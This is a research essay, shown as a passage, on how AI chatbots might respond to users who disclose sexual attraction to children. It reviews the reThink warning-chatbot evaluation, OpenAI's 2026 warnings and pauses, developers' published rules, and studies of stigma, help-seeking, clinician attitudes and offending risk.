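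Another reason is the number of people involved. Smith cites a National Crime Agency estimate that up to 830,000 adults in the United Kingdom pose some degree of sexual risk to children. The police arrest only a small share of those who view child sexual abuse images, but a chatbot can easily show a warning to everyone who triggers it.

### How the reThink chatbot works

The charity tested this approach on Pornhub's UK site with two partners: the Internet Watch Foundation, which gets sexual images of children removed from the internet, and Aylo, the company that operates Pornhub. The site had shown a warning page since February 2021. In March 2022 the partners added a chatbot called reThink, which works as follows:

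1. A user searches for a term on Aylo's list of banned terms. The list runs to tens of thousands of entries and draws on others kept by charities and the police.
2. The site shows a warning page, which explains that it bans the term because of its association with sexual images of children.
3. A chat window appears in the corner of the page, much like the customer service chat on a shopping site, and invites the user to talk.
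4. The user clicks on ready-made buttons or types a message. The charity's clinicians and psychologists wrote all the replies beforehand, and the software only chooses among them.
5. The chatbot offers Stop It Now's helpline, email, live chat and online self-help. It can also suggest a suicide prevention line or urgent mental health care.

The chat is anonymous, but the partners would give the police any usable information about a crime or a child in danger. The warning and the chatbot don't lock the user out, so he can close the window and search for something legal.

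### What happened to the searches

In *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (2024), Scanlan and Prichard, both of the University of Tasmania, and their colleagues assessed the project for the Internet Watch Foundation. They used data from the chatbot's first 18 months and some earlier data. About one search in a thousand used a banned term, but that still meant between 2,352 and 7,044 such searches a day while the chatbot was running.

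In the best-known result, on repeat searches, the warning appeared in 2,178,513 sessions over one year, and only once in almost 82% of them. Smith concludes that for these sessions "just one warning was enough". But the evaluators also found 5,637 sessions in which the user kept searching for banned terms however often the warning appeared.

The 82% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A session is the activity that Aylo could link to one browser on one device, and 69% of the sessions with a warning lasted less than a day. Someone who opened a private window, switched to another phone or went to a different site would count as having stopped. Nobody knows how many sessions would have contained only one banned search without a warning. Some of the terms were also ambiguous, so some users may never have been looking for material involving children.

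Still, many users plainly were, since in 37% of the sessions with a warning, the user's first action on the site was a banned search. These users made far fewer searches than those who started with something else, but they watched a similar number of videos. The evaluators inferred that many stayed and watched legal pornography instead, though they could not see whether anyone also looked for CSAM elsewhere.

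Changes over time are more informative, because the partners switched the chatbot off for four weeks in July 2023 and left the warning page in place. Scanlan and colleagues compared that month with the two previous Julys:

| Period | Chatbot | Banned searches per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Not yet launched | 101 |
| July 2022 | On | 80 |
| July 2023 | Off | 88 |

All three differences are statistically significant, and the pattern is consistent with the chatbot deterring some searches. But the partners had reworded the warning page twice in the two months before the switch-off, so removing the chatbot was not the only change. After the chatbot came back in August 2023, the share of banned searches was not significantly different from the period with only the warning page. The evaluators caution that these last phases were short, and Smith considers them too short for any formal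 analysis.

The evaluation also could not measure the effect of the warning page itself, because Aylo supplied no data from before the page was introduced. The partners showed the chatbot to everyone in the UK who triggered it, so there was no randomly chosen group without it for comparison. The share of banned searches fell over the whole project, but users may have learned which words to avoid or moved to other sites. Aylo also kept updating the list of banned terms, which could change the count even if users' behaviour stayed the same. A modest deterrent effect is likely, but its size is unknown.

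### How many people took up the offer of help

Very few users followed the referral:

| Outcome, March 2022 to August 2023 | Number | Roughly one for every |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to the chatbot for information about Stop It Now | 1,656 | 1,700 displays |
| Visits to the Stop It Now website through the chatbot | 490 | 5,700 displays |
| Helpline calls and chats linked to the project | 68, from 46 people | 41,000 displays |

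The ratios assume 2.8 million displays, but that number is uncertain. The Internet Watch Foundation counted 2.77 million chatbot sessions, one of Aylo's records showed 2.19 million for the whole period, and another showed 2.79 million for a single year. One person may also account for many displays, so the share of people who asked for help may have been higher than the share of displays that led to a request.

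The helpline figure could be too low or too high. Staff could link a contact to the project only if the caller mentioned a chatbot or a warning, and people who called weeks later may not have mentioned either. But some callers said they had seen the message on other platforms, such as 4chan or Facebook. Total use of the helpline rose during the project, but it had already been rising every year.

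Interest also faded, with requests for information falling faster than the number of times the chatbot appeared. The drop was steepest after the first three months. Visits to the website surged at first, then settled at a lower level. Scanlan and colleagues suspect that the chatbot often appeared to people who had already seen and ignored the same message, and they suggest varying the message.

Static warnings, a simpler tool than the chatbot, may have directed more people to help. Smith reports that the chatbot supplied about 20% of visits to the charity's page for people coming from Aylo's sites, and that static warnings supplied the rest. The warnings ran on several of Aylo's sites, so the comparison somewhat favors them.

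Some people who called the helpline wanted to change their behaviour and called more than once. Others were panicking that the police would come, or wanted staff to remove the warning so they could go on watching. Smith describes "Alex", a married father who said he had searched only for adult pornography about sexual domination. The warning frightened him so much that he slept and ate badly. He called twice, accepted advice to limit his internet use and see his doctor, and decided to tell his wife.

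Alex called because he was afraid, which counts against the view that a confronting message always drives people away. But his is a single story that the charity chose to publish, and people whom the warning scared into silence left no record.

### What the typed conversations revealed

About 80% of the chatbot's users used only the buttons, and these exchanges mostly went well. The evaluators could read only 132 conversations, and the chatbot handled about half of the ones with typed messages badly. Many of these users were angry, and several insulted it. One said that a search had been an accident and asked how to get rid of the page.

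Another user asked why they liked young girls. This is the closest thing to a disclosure that Scanlan and colleagues quote, and a tool built to route people to a helpline was poorly equipped to answer it. The researchers recommend that later versions be "empathetic without being therapeutic", which is a fair description of how a general chatbot should respond under the middle position. They also suggest adding a better-known service, such as Samaritans, for users who are depressed or suicidal.

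The project also exposed a practical fault. Use of the chatbot peaked at about 10 pm, but the helpline closed at 9 pm from Monday to Thursday, at 5 pm on Friday, and all weekend. The live chat ran for only a few hours a day. Referrals at the busiest time therefore sent people to a service that could not answer. The evaluators want longer opening hours and a way to transfer users directly from the chatbot to a member of staff. A company that refers users in many countries would have the same problem on a larger scale, because it would need to know which services are open in each place and language.

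### Randomized tests of warnings

Jeremy Prichard, one of the evaluators, has also tested warnings in randomized experiments, which avoid the main weakness of the Pornhub data. In *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users Attempting to Access "Barely Legal" Pornography*, Prichard and colleagues set up a decoy website that appeared to offer pornography of adults who look very young. A random selection of the men who tried to visit it saw a warning first, while the rest went straight to the entrance. Those who saw a warning were less likely to try to enter. A later experiment used a decoy site that invited men to share sexual images, and a warning again reduced the number who went ahead.

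These experiments are better evidence than the Pornhub figures that a warning can change what someone does in the next few seconds. For ethical and legal reasons the researchers could not offer CSAM, so they had to assume that men looking for it would react similarly. The main outcome was whether a man continued to the site, which gives little evidence of whether he looked elsewhere and none of whether a warning leads people to treatment.

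### When the user has asked for nothing illegal

Much of this approach doesn't make sense for someone who discloses an attraction and requests nothing. Three of the charity's four messages are about viewing illegal images. A user commits no crime by writing that he is attracted to children, and warning him about the consequences for his family would accuse him of something he may never have done. He also has no search to abandon, so reThink's best result, fewer searches, doesn't apply to him.

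The remaining parts are the referral and the statement that abuse is wrong. The referral suits a man who has not offended well enough, since Stop It Now is open to people like him too. But the referral was the part of reThink with the least visible effect.

That poor result may not apply to people who bring up their attraction themselves. Pornhub users had come to the site for pornography, many were probably aroused, and the chatbot interrupted them with an offer they had not sought. Someone who tells a chatbot about his attraction and asks what to do is more like the callers who wanted help than the users who typed insults. Uptake could be much higher among such people, or it could stay low, because a person who chose a chatbot to avoid telling a human may not want to be referred to one. No published trial appears to have tested this.

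The wording also needs more care, because Pornhub's warning responded to something the user had done, whereas a chatbot giving the same warning after a disclosure would be responding to the person's attraction. Li and colleagues argued that when a refusal includes a helpline number, the concern can sound like an accusation. A developer could reduce this risk by saying that the rule about abuse applies to everyone and by presenting the service as one people use before anything has happened.

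The position is weakest when the user replies to the referral that he is too afraid to call. If the chatbot only repeats the number, it does little more than reThink did with typed messages. But without becoming a therapist, it could tell him whether the call is anonymous, what the person on the line will ask, and what would lead staff to contact the police. Many of the fears that researchers report among people with this attraction are about these things. Once a chatbot answers such questions, a referral is fairly close to a supportive conversation, and the two differ mainly over how long the chatbot should keep discussing the person's distress.

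### OpenAI's warnings of November 2026

OpenAI combines a version of the charities' approach with a suspension in ChatGPT. It announced "interventions that interrupt harmful behavior and point people toward help" in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* on November 16, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), a user who tries to find abusive material sees a warning that explains the consequences and directs him to help. OpenAI then removes the conversation and pauses his access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, but keeps the route to specialist support open. Repeated violations may lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities.

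Two child-protection organizations, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation and Protect Children, advised on the design, as did Caoilte Ó Ciardha of the University of Kent and Joel Scanlan, lead author of the reThink evaluation.

The pause differs significantly from reThink, which let Pornhub users carry on with something legal, as many apparently did. ChatGPT refers the user to help but also stops him from asking a follow-up question for a day. That loss is easy to justify for someone who was trying to obtain CSAM. The reThink results do not show whether a suspension makes people more or less likely to use the support on offer, because reThink suspended nobody.

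The published descriptions suggest that a disclosure alone should not set off the warning. Newsroom America refers to attempts to find abusive material, and Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) refers to "prompts seeking material that sexualizes children". A user who writes that he is attracted to children and has told no one is seeking neither. But neither account states that disclosures are exempt, and some messages will be hard to classify. A man who writes that he keeps looking for such images and wants to stop has mentioned the material without asking for it. If an automated system misread him, he would be unable to continue the conversation for a day, just as he asked for help, although he would still see where to find it.

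Clearer guidance may come from the Tech Coalition, an industry body that works on child safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have jointly commissioned it to write guidance on responding to disclosures of child sexual exploitation and abuse in AI systems. That description covers a child who reports abuse, and perhaps an adult who admits committing it, but it doesn't obviously cover an adult who discloses an attraction and no offence.

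Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes a plan OpenAI announced on October 30 to extend its use of ended conversations to ChatGPT users who fixate on violence or on seriously harming another person. Applying the plan to people who fear that they might abuse a child would be a separate decision, but it indicates that the company is willing to end a conversation because of what the user seems preoccupied with, even if he has requested nothing forbidden.

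### What the developers' published rules cover

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave, was revised on October 29, 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists harm minimization and care among the five values that organize the new version. Harm minimization includes keeping to firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of a reply. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. A new subsection explains how the model should use a conversation's context to understand the user's intent.

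Both sides could cite these principles, which are too general to determine how long a chatbot should talk with someone who discloses an attraction. Firm boundaries support refusing sexual content involving children outright, and attention to context supports treating a frightened user differently from one who wants such content.

The more specific rules are about content. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the prohibited content category in the early-2025 version contained only sexual content involving minors. A chatbot that answers a disclosure by condemning abuse and naming a helpline produces no such content. Mowshowitz (2026) finds in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the new version is similar to the old one in practice. Written rules are an imperfect guide to what users see, and OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that its models did not yet fully follow the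 Spec.

Anthropic's rules draw a similar line. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 lists generating CSAM among the few things Claude must never do, whatever the instructions or arguments. The company's usage policy forbids people to use Claude to produce CSAM, groom children or sexualize anyone under 18. These prohibitions all concern what a user does or tries to obtain, so a bare statement of attraction breaches none of them. For messages less clear-cut than a request for CSAM, the constitution recommends imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same words and choosing the reply that would be best across the whole group. Under the constitution, Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look for help elsewhere.

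In August 2025, Anthropic also gave two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end a conversation themselves, mainly as a precaution in case such systems have welfare that matters. Anthropic said that requests for sexual content involving minors were among those that had led the model to show apparent distress in testing. Claude is supposed to end a conversation only when the user asks it to, or after several attempts to redirect a persistently abusive user have failed. The user can't add to the closed chat but can start a new one immediately, so the measure is milder than OpenAI's 24-hour pause.

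Under those instructions, Claude could close the chat after repeated demands for sexual content about children, but not over a single disclosure. Anthropic also told Claude not to end a conversation when the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else, so Claude should keep talking to a man who writes that he is afraid of what he might do to a child tonight.

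## Does stigma keep people from seeking help?

The case against refusal assumes that fear of rejection keeps many people from getting help. A referral is of little use to someone too frightened to follow it. Researchers have tested the assumption in two ways. Some asked people what had stopped them from seeking help, and those who recruited through forums and treatment programmes usually heard that stigma was a reason. Others checked whether people who report more stigma are less willing to seek treatment, and found that it depends on the kind of stigma.

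### What people say stopped them

In 2017 Levenson, Willis and Vicencio surveyed 372 people in treatment for sexual offending and found that only about 20% had tried to talk to anyone about their sexual interests before their arrest. Shame and secrecy often kept respondents from seeking help. They had also worried about confidentiality and about the social and legal consequences, and some could not afford a therapist or find a competent one.

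They gave these reasons after an arrest, when it may be easier to say they were too ashamed to ask for help than to say they did not want to stop. The survey also left out people who had similar interests, asked for help and never offended. It therefore can't show how many of the 372 would have accepted help if asking had been easier, or whether help would have prevented their offences.

Surveys outside the criminal justice system avoid that problem, but they recruit most participants through forums and support groups. B4U-ACT, an American organization that tries to improve mental health care for people attracted to children, ran one of these surveys. *Clinician Stigma and Willingness to Treat Those With Sexual Interest in Children* (Roche and Stephens, 2022) reports that 82% of respondents thought they would benefit from mental health services, but 58% said they would not seek help. Many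 feared that the clinician would judge them. If everyone answered both questions, at least 40% thought services would help them and still did not intend to use them. In another study cited by Roche and Stephens, 48% of participants said going without help had led to problems such as depression, isolation or suicidal thoughts.

These figures suggest a large unmet need, at least among people who answer such surveys. People who fill in a questionnaire about mental health care are probably more interested in it than people who don't.

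The project behind the "I can't talk about that" paper, which named stigma and fear of discovery as the main barriers, recruited in a similar way. Levenson, Grady and Patrick (2019) explain in *Understanding the Obstacles to Help-Seeking for Minor-Attracted Persons* that Stop It Now! and an online support group helped them reach 293 people, 154 of whom answered every question. Some participants said mental health professionals had reinforced their shame. Other people objected to joining a study about preventing abuse because, they said, many people with the attraction pose no risk.

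Yet according to Schmidt and Niehaus, 75% of participants had sought professional help despite the barriers they described. Fewer than half of these had found it helpful. Participants valued therapists who did not judge them, knew about the attraction, made the limits of confidentiality clear and charged a manageable fee. In this group, stigma may have delayed help or made it worse more often than it prevented it.

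### People who see no need for help

Forum members have already recognized their attraction, and many have thought a good deal about how others see it. Martinec Nováková, Krejčová and colleagues (2025) looked for people who might not have done so. For *Formal help-seeking among community-based Czech individuals with sexual interest in minors*, they used two commercial survey panels, whose members answer questionnaires on many subjects for rewards. In early 2020 they invited 5,422 members and selected 97 adults, 78 of them men, who reported strong arousal at the idea of sexual contact with a child under 15.

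Only 12 of the 97 had ever sought formal help for their sexual interests. Almost half of those 12 had consulted websites, and few had approached a professional. Two-thirds of the whole sample said that nobody knew about their interests. The 85 who had not sought help picked their reasons from a list, and could choose more than one:

| Reason for not seeking help | Number of people (out of 85) |
|---|---|
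| I do not need help with this | 63 |
| I can control myself and will not harm anyone | 15 |
| Someone might report me to the authorities | 5 |
| The professional might react negatively | 5 |
| The professional might breach confidentiality | 3 |
| I am not sure how to find a competent practitioner | 2 |
| Money | 2 |

Judging by these answers, fear of how a professional would behave put off at most 13 people, or 15%. This result is very different from those of the forum surveys.

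Of the 63 people who saw no need for help, 21 still rated at least one item on a separate list of concerns as urgent or very urgent. Across the whole sample, the most common urgent concerns were quality of life, anxiety or depression, and finding a partner. Only seven people urgently wanted to reduce their attraction to minors. A therapist could help with most of these problems, but the people who had them did not see their sexual interests as something to seek help for.

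Some respondents who answered "no need" may have been afraid. One respondent predicted that it was "only a matter of time" before such people faced compulsory supervision. Others may never have thought of themselves as attracted to children, since the researchers had selected them by their reaction to a hypothetical scenario. One said they had not sought help because bisexuality does not require any.

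Martinec Nováková and colleagues also tested whether perceived stigma predicted past help-seeking, and found no link. This is weak evidence about attraction to children, because they had reworded the stigma questions to ask how most Czechs view people who fantasize about sexual violence against adults. They did this to avoid implying that the respondents' own interests were a problem. Only the urgency of a person's concerns clearly predicted having sought help, and even this is uncertain, because people rated their concerns at the time of the survey and may have sought help years earlier.

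A large German survey of men also found little demand for treatment. According to Schmidt and Niehaus, only 12% of those with a sexual interest in prepubescent children had thought about seeking it. B4U-ACT asked a different question, but the gap between 12% and its 82% is too large for wording alone to explain. It probably also reflects who took part.

Someone who tells a chatbot about his attraction has recognized it, and in that respect he resembles the forum members more than the Czech panel. But some users will mention the attraction without wanting treatment for it. Such a user may not be worried that a therapist will judge him, so he may not need reassurance about that. He may be more interested in help with the depression or loneliness he already complains about.

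### Three measures of stigma

People can be wrong about their own reasons, so we should also check whether those who report more stigma are more reluctant to seek help. The most detailed test is the 2024 study in which Jahnke and colleagues distinguished several forms of stigma. They posted a survey on English- and German-language forums in early 2021. After removing careless or dishonest answers and people who were more attracted to adults than to children, they had 283 participants, of whom 88% were male and 19% had been convicted of a sexual crime involving children.

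Ten questions measured each person's attitude to professional help: how open they were to it, how much they valued it, and whether they preferred to cope alone. The researchers then compared this attitude with three measures of stigma, each scored from 1 to 7:

| Measure | What the questions covered | Average score | Correlation with a positive attitude to seeking help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expecting bad treatment by a therapist | Whether a therapist who learned of the attraction would show less respect, act harmfully or end the treatment | 4.05 | −0.27 |
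| General anticipated stigma | Fear of rejection by other people, and efforts to hide the attraction from them | 5.90 | −0.02 |
| Internalized stigma | Negative feelings about having the attraction, such as depression when thinking about it | 3.70 | +0.26 |

A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 or +1 means a perfect one. People who expected a therapist to treat them badly tended to have a somewhat worse attitude to seeking help, while people who thought badly of themselves tended to have a somewhat better one. Fear of other people in general was not detectably related to attitudes. The first two links are modest, and each accounts for only about 7% of the variation in attitudes.

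The researchers attribute the first two results to how specific the questions were. What someone expects from therapists is likely to affect their attitude to therapy more than what they expect from people in general. A man may be certain his colleagues would shun him and still trust a psychologist to keep his secret. General fear was also very high in this group, averaging 5.90 out of 7, so it may not differ much between people who want help and people who don't.

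Internalized stigma may instead lead people to seek treatment, because shame is painful and they want relief. An earlier study that Jahnke and colleagues cite also found that people with more internalized stigma were more motivated to improve their lives, including by seeking treatment. But general psychological distress did not explain the link when the researchers tested for this.

Another possible explanation is that some people with low scores are content with being attracted to children and see nothing to treat. Some of the questions were about positive feelings towards the attraction, and having those feelings counted as a lack of internalized stigma. Both explanations could be true, and a survey taken at a single point in time cannot distinguish between them.

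Participants with more internalized stigma were considerably more distressed and slightly more likely to expect bad treatment by a therapist. Shaming users is therefore a doubtful way for a chatbot to steer them into therapy, because it could strengthen that expectation, which is associated with avoiding help.

### What this leaves of the argument

These results support the claim that people who expect a therapist to treat them badly tend to think less well of seeking therapy, which is narrower than the claim that stigma deters people from seeking help. Society's hostility in general did not predict attitudes to treatment in this study, though it may still do harm in other ways.

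Even the narrower claim is about attitudes, and nobody followed the 283 participants to see who later made an appointment. Earlier research with other groups found that scores on the attitude scale correlate with having sought treatment in the past, so they probably have some bearing on behaviour. However, the scale's questions are about help with emotional problems, and a man who would see a therapist about depression might not see one about the risk that he will offend.

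The direction of cause and effect is uncertain too. Fear of a bad reaction may put people off therapy, but a bad experience in therapy may have produced both the fear and the reluctance. Someone who has other reasons for not wanting treatment may also find it convenient to believe that therapists are hostile.

If the narrower claim is right, a chatbot's refusal would deter a user from seeking help mainly by changing what he expects from a therapist. Participants were close to certain that people in general would reject them, but their average expectation of therapists was almost exactly at the midpoint of the scale, so a chatbot's reply might make a user more or less hopeful about therapists, depending on how good it was. The survey doesn't show whether he would draw any conclusion about therapists from it.

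Knowledge of therapy mattered at least as much as stigma. Participants who said they knew more about it, including their rights as patients, had a better attitude to seeking help (a correlation of +0.30). They were also less likely to expect bad treatment, which explained part of the link. This favours a reply that explains how therapy works over one that only expresses sympathy or gives a telephone number. But Jahnke and colleagues caution that online mental health education has a limited record of improving attitudes to treatment, even when it increases knowledge.

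### How clinicians respond

A chatbot can honestly reassure a user about therapists only if therapists treat clients with a sexual interest in children reasonably well. Roche and Stephens tested this with 101 clinicians and trainees in Canada and the United States. Each read one of four randomly assigned descriptions of such a client and decided whether to accept him for treatment.

Overall, 77% accepted. Acceptance was 91% for a client who had never offended and wanted help with low mood, and 84% for one who had never offended and wanted help managing his sexual interest. For a client who had abused a child, it was about 85% if he wanted help with low mood but 52% if he wanted help managing his sexual interest, although treating him may matter most to children's safety.

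These figures are probably too optimistic. Half of the participants already considered themselves competent to treat people with this attraction, and all but one of them accepted the client, compared with 57% of the rest. The researchers also advertised a training workshop alongside the survey, which may have attracted clinicians interested in the subject. Only about 25 people read each description, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

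The Swiss survey by Schmidt and Niehaus comes closer to what a client would find by contacting an ordinary practice. It covered 427 psychologists, psychiatrists and other therapists who had treated outpatients, most of whom had no special training in this area. An earlier study of psychotherapists in training, which both research teams cite, falls between the two:

| Clinicians | Unwilling to treat a client who has never offended | Unwilling to treat a client who has offended |
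|---|---|---|
| North American clinicians (Roche and Stephens) | 13% | 32% |
| Psychotherapists in training | 20% | 60% |
| Swiss outpatient therapists (Schmidt and Niehaus) | 44.5% | 63% |

In an older German survey, 95% of psychotherapists refused to work with "pedophiles". The word may have contributed to the refusals, because it leaves unclear whether the client has offended. Going by the Swiss figures, a client who has never offended and calls a therapist at random could expect a refusal about half the time. Even that may understate the problem, since only about 7% of the emailed invitations led to a completed survey, and therapists who want nothing to do with the subject had little reason to answer.

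Most of these refusals do not seem to come from open hostility. Of the 23 clinicians who declined in the North American study, 14 cited only a lack of competence, and just one cited only personal beliefs. The Swiss therapists most often cited their lack of qualifications, followed by fear that a mistake in treatment could lead to the abuse of a child. *Held back by limited experience training and therapeutic confidence* (2023), a smaller survey of 61 Czech practitioners, found a similar pattern. Still, lack of competence is a more respectable reason to give than dislike, and the North American clinicians who declined had markedly higher stigma scores than those who accepted.

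Therapists were also more open than the public. Three-quarters of the Swiss therapists were willing to talk to a person with the attraction who had never offended, compared with a third of the German public. But one in five of the therapists believed that sexual interest in children sooner or later leads to abuse, and 40% wanted compulsory therapy even for people who had never offended.

Family doctors may be less welcoming than therapists. *Primary Health Professionals' Beliefs, Experiences, and Willingness to Treat Minor-Attracted Persons* (Lievesley, Swaby and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 220 health professionals without specialist training, mostly in the United Kingdom, and found that general medical staff held more negative views than mental health staff. The medical staff did not differ significantly from the public on whether people choose the attraction. Only 23% of the medical staff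 and 43% of the mental health staff identified the correct definition of pedophilia.

About a third of the professionals in the British sample had heard a patient disclose sexual attraction to children, and they felt more competent and more willing to treat such patients than the others did. Experience may have made them more comfortable, or patients may have chosen to confide in professionals who already seemed approachable.

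### Fear of being reported

The British survey suggests that people who have done nothing illegal have some reason to fear that a professional will report them. Participants read about Luke, a patient with no criminal record who has sexual thoughts about children, finds them hard to manage and says he has no interest in offending. On a scale from 1 to 6, participants' willingness to tell the police averaged 2.6, but their willingness to tell a local child-protection team averaged 4.1. When Luke later revealed that he was a schoolteacher, the ratings rose to 3.7 and 5.1.

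Roughly three-quarters of professionals who had never heard anyone disclose the attraction said they would make a report. Actual reporting was less alarming, since about a third of those who had treated someone with the attraction had reported a patient to another agency, and some of those patients may have posed a real danger.

How a client is described also matters. In a study of social service students that Schmidt and Niehaus cite, 54% agreed that they would report a client to the police if he was described as "a pedophile", with no mention of an offence. Only 7% would report someone described as having a sexual interest in children but never having offended. A client who can explain the difference between attraction and offending may therefore get a fairer hearing. Jahnke and colleagues suggest teaching clients to do this, but warn against encouraging anyone at risk of offending to play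 down that risk.

### Where a referral should lead

Some people reasonably expect a therapist to turn them away. A therapist who declines can still help by recommending a colleague, and 83% of the Swiss therapists said they did this with clients they could not treat. Of the 74 who did not, most had no idea where to send them. Professionals in the British survey tended to disagree that they had an appropriate service to refer such patients to, which fits the shortage of care that Salter and colleagues describe.

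A chatbot that advises a user to see a therapist or doctor may therefore send him to someone who is unwilling to treat him or doesn't know how. A refusal from a clinician would probably confirm his fears more strongly than a refusal from software. Naming a service that specializes in this group lowers that risk, if one exists where he lives and has room for him.

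## Does rejection make offending more likely?

The strong claim about refusal holds only if rejection makes people more silent or withdrawn, and if withdrawal then makes them more likely to offend. Researchers have collected many accounts of rejection and a good deal of data on loneliness and offending, but they have rarely followed the same people over time to see whether rejection leads to withdrawal and then to offending.

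### What happens after a rejection

*The Treatment Needs and Experiences of Pedohebephiles* (Chronos, Jahnke and Blagden, 2024), a systematic review of 40 studies, includes 20 in which people attracted to children described their treatment. Some said that a counsellor had abandoned them once they admitted the attraction. Others described hostility, shaming, a breach of confidentiality, or a report to the police or social services. In a study of people who had never offended, participants complained that therapists treated them as "walking time bombs".

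Good experiences were also common. In one of the studies, 53.5% of participants called their counselling positive and 46.5% called it negative. In another, people who had sought help for the attraction rated that help 5.6 out of 10 on average. Satisfied participants usually mentioned a therapist who listened and did not judge them.

The review does not establish what people did after a bad experience. Some of those who described rejection were clients of the German prevention project, which suggests that they had sought help again. But these studies probably miss people who gave up after one rejection and never mentioned their attraction again.

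Friends and relatives seem to react better than one might expect. *What do women with sexual interest in children tell us* covers 28 women who had told someone about their attraction and described the response. The researchers counted 24 positive reactions, such as acceptance or support, and 7 negative ones, including disbelief and an end to contact. An earlier study of men had a similar result. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that people confide in those they expect to react well. One participant said, "I am careful about who I confide in." A positive reaction isn't necessarily safe, because in four cases the other person "agreed with" the sexual interest.

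*Understanding the lived experience of British non-offending paedophiles* (Dymond and Duff, 2020) summarizes the research that comes closest to linking rejection with later silence. In interviews, men who had disclosed their attraction described reactions ranging from full acceptance to outright discrimination. Dymond and Duff write that because reactions vary so much, many people with the attraction keep it secret and withdraw from others.

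But people can stay silent without ever having been turned away. A woman quoted in *We Do Exist* said she would never tell her family, because her older sister had been sexually abused as a child and she expected them all to hate her. She could tell strangers anonymously, "but even that is difficult sometimes". She stayed silent because she expected rejection, and a chatbot's refusal could at most strengthen that expectation.

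Rejection happens, and expecting it keeps some people quiet. Another rejection could plausibly make them even less willing to speak, but none of these studies measured that effect. If it exists, it may be largest the first time a person tells anyone, when they can only guess how others will react.

### The stigma framework and its own survey

Jahnke and colleagues proposed that the stress of being stigmatized may lead to abuse through emotional problems, loneliness and withdrawal, distorted beliefs, and reluctance to seek treatment. They tested part of this account in a survey of 104 German men.

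The survey measured stress in two ways. Some questions asked how hostile the men thought most Germans were, and others asked how much they feared discovery and how far they went to prevent it. The researchers then looked for links with each of the four routes:

| What the survey measured | Linked to fear of discovery? |
|---|---|
| Psychological symptoms, such as anxiety and depression | Yes |
| Low self-esteem | Yes |
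| Fear of other people's negative judgments | Yes |
| Responding to stress with self-preoccupation and wishful thinking | Yes |
| Loneliness | Yes |
| Beliefs that excuse sex with children | No |
| Low confidence in controlling sexual urges towards children | No |
| Motivation to seek treatment | No |

The links with emotional and social problems were moderate. For example, the correlation between fear of discovery and loneliness was 0.44. After the researchers allowed for age, education, relationship status and a tendency to give socially acceptable answers, the two stress measures together still explained 19% of the variation in loneliness and 24% in psychological symptoms.

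The survey therefore supports the part of the framework about suffering, but not the part closest to offending. A man's belief that the public was hostile mattered even less than his fear of discovery, and was not linked to loneliness, distress or excuses for abuse, possibly because people can know that others despise them without accepting that judgment.

The negative results are not decisive. A survey of 104 people will usually detect a correlation of about 0.27 or more but can easily miss a weaker one. Jahnke and colleagues suggest that forum members may already have escaped the isolation that lets distorted beliefs grow. They also worry that the questionnaire on beliefs, written for convicted offenders, may have irritated some participants. Still, the questionnaire seems to have measured something real, because men with previous convictions scored differently from men without them.

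In one contrary result, men who thought the public was more hostile were slightly more likely to have offended in the past, with a correlation of 0.19. This narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and could be chance. If it is real, it might only mean that men learn how the public sees them when they go through a police investigation.

### Shame, suppressed thoughts and avoiding children

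Shame could raise the risk of offending even if loneliness does not, particularly if thoughts about children rebound when people suppress them, as Lievesley and colleagues suspect. They surveyed 183 members of online forums and support groups who said they were attracted to minors, and measured how hard each person tried to suppress unwanted thoughts of any kind.

People who suppressed their thoughts more tended to feel more shame (a correlation of 0.50) and guilt (0.43) about their attraction, although only 82 people answered the questions on these feelings. People who suppressed more also tended to have lower well-being (−0.38) and less hope for the future (−0.39). Participants' average suppression score was close to that of patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder in another study. The survey did not measure offending or test whether the thoughts came back, so these results do not show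 that suppression leads to abuse.

Two other results have opposite implications for risk. People who suppressed more rated their own self-control lower (−0.46), which could mean a higher risk of offending if the weakness extends to sexual impulses. But they were also more likely to avoid children (0.36), which reduces opportunities for abuse. Lievesley and colleagues interpret the avoidance as a sign of internalized stigma. The person may have accepted the idea that he is dangerous, or may fear that someone will notice how he behaves around children. The avoidance could still protect children under either explanation.

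The three British men whom Dymond and Duff interviewed had come to believe that fighting the attraction was harmful. One said that repressing these feelings was "likely to end up far worse" than acknowledging them. But all three had declared that they had never offended, and the researchers had warned that they would end the interview and inform the authorities if anyone disclosed a crime. The interviews therefore can't show what repression does to people who go on to offend.

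If shame made offending more likely, we might expect men who accept their attraction to offend less. Konrad, Heid and colleagues (2025), in *Acceptance of sexual attraction and its link to psychological distress*, looked for this pattern among 197 men attracted to children who had contacted a Berlin treatment project. Most reported a recent offence, usually involving only CSAM, and 16% reported none. The median acceptance score was 22, on a scale from 9 to 45, whether the men had recently used CSAM, abused a child, done both or done neither.

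Men with higher acceptance scores reported slightly more frequent sexual activity with minors, though the link was too weak to be reliable. In an earlier study of 79 men, almost all of whom had offended at some point, the same link was stronger, with a correlation of 0.30. Accepting the attraction may weaken a man's resistance to acting on it, or a man who has offended may come to accept the attraction to feel better about what he did.

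The word "acceptance" also covers different attitudes. One item in the Berlin questionnaire was about enjoying sexual fantasies without a bad conscience, whereas most therapists who encourage acceptance mean acknowledging the attraction and controlling it. A chatbot that relieves a user's shame may therefore ease his distress without making children safer. Telling him that he did not choose the attraction would be safer than telling him that there is nothing wrong with it.

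### Loneliness, relationships, self-esteem and distress

The wider research on sexual offending provides a tougher test, because it includes thousands of people known to have offended. Three reviews are especially useful, and they compare different groups.

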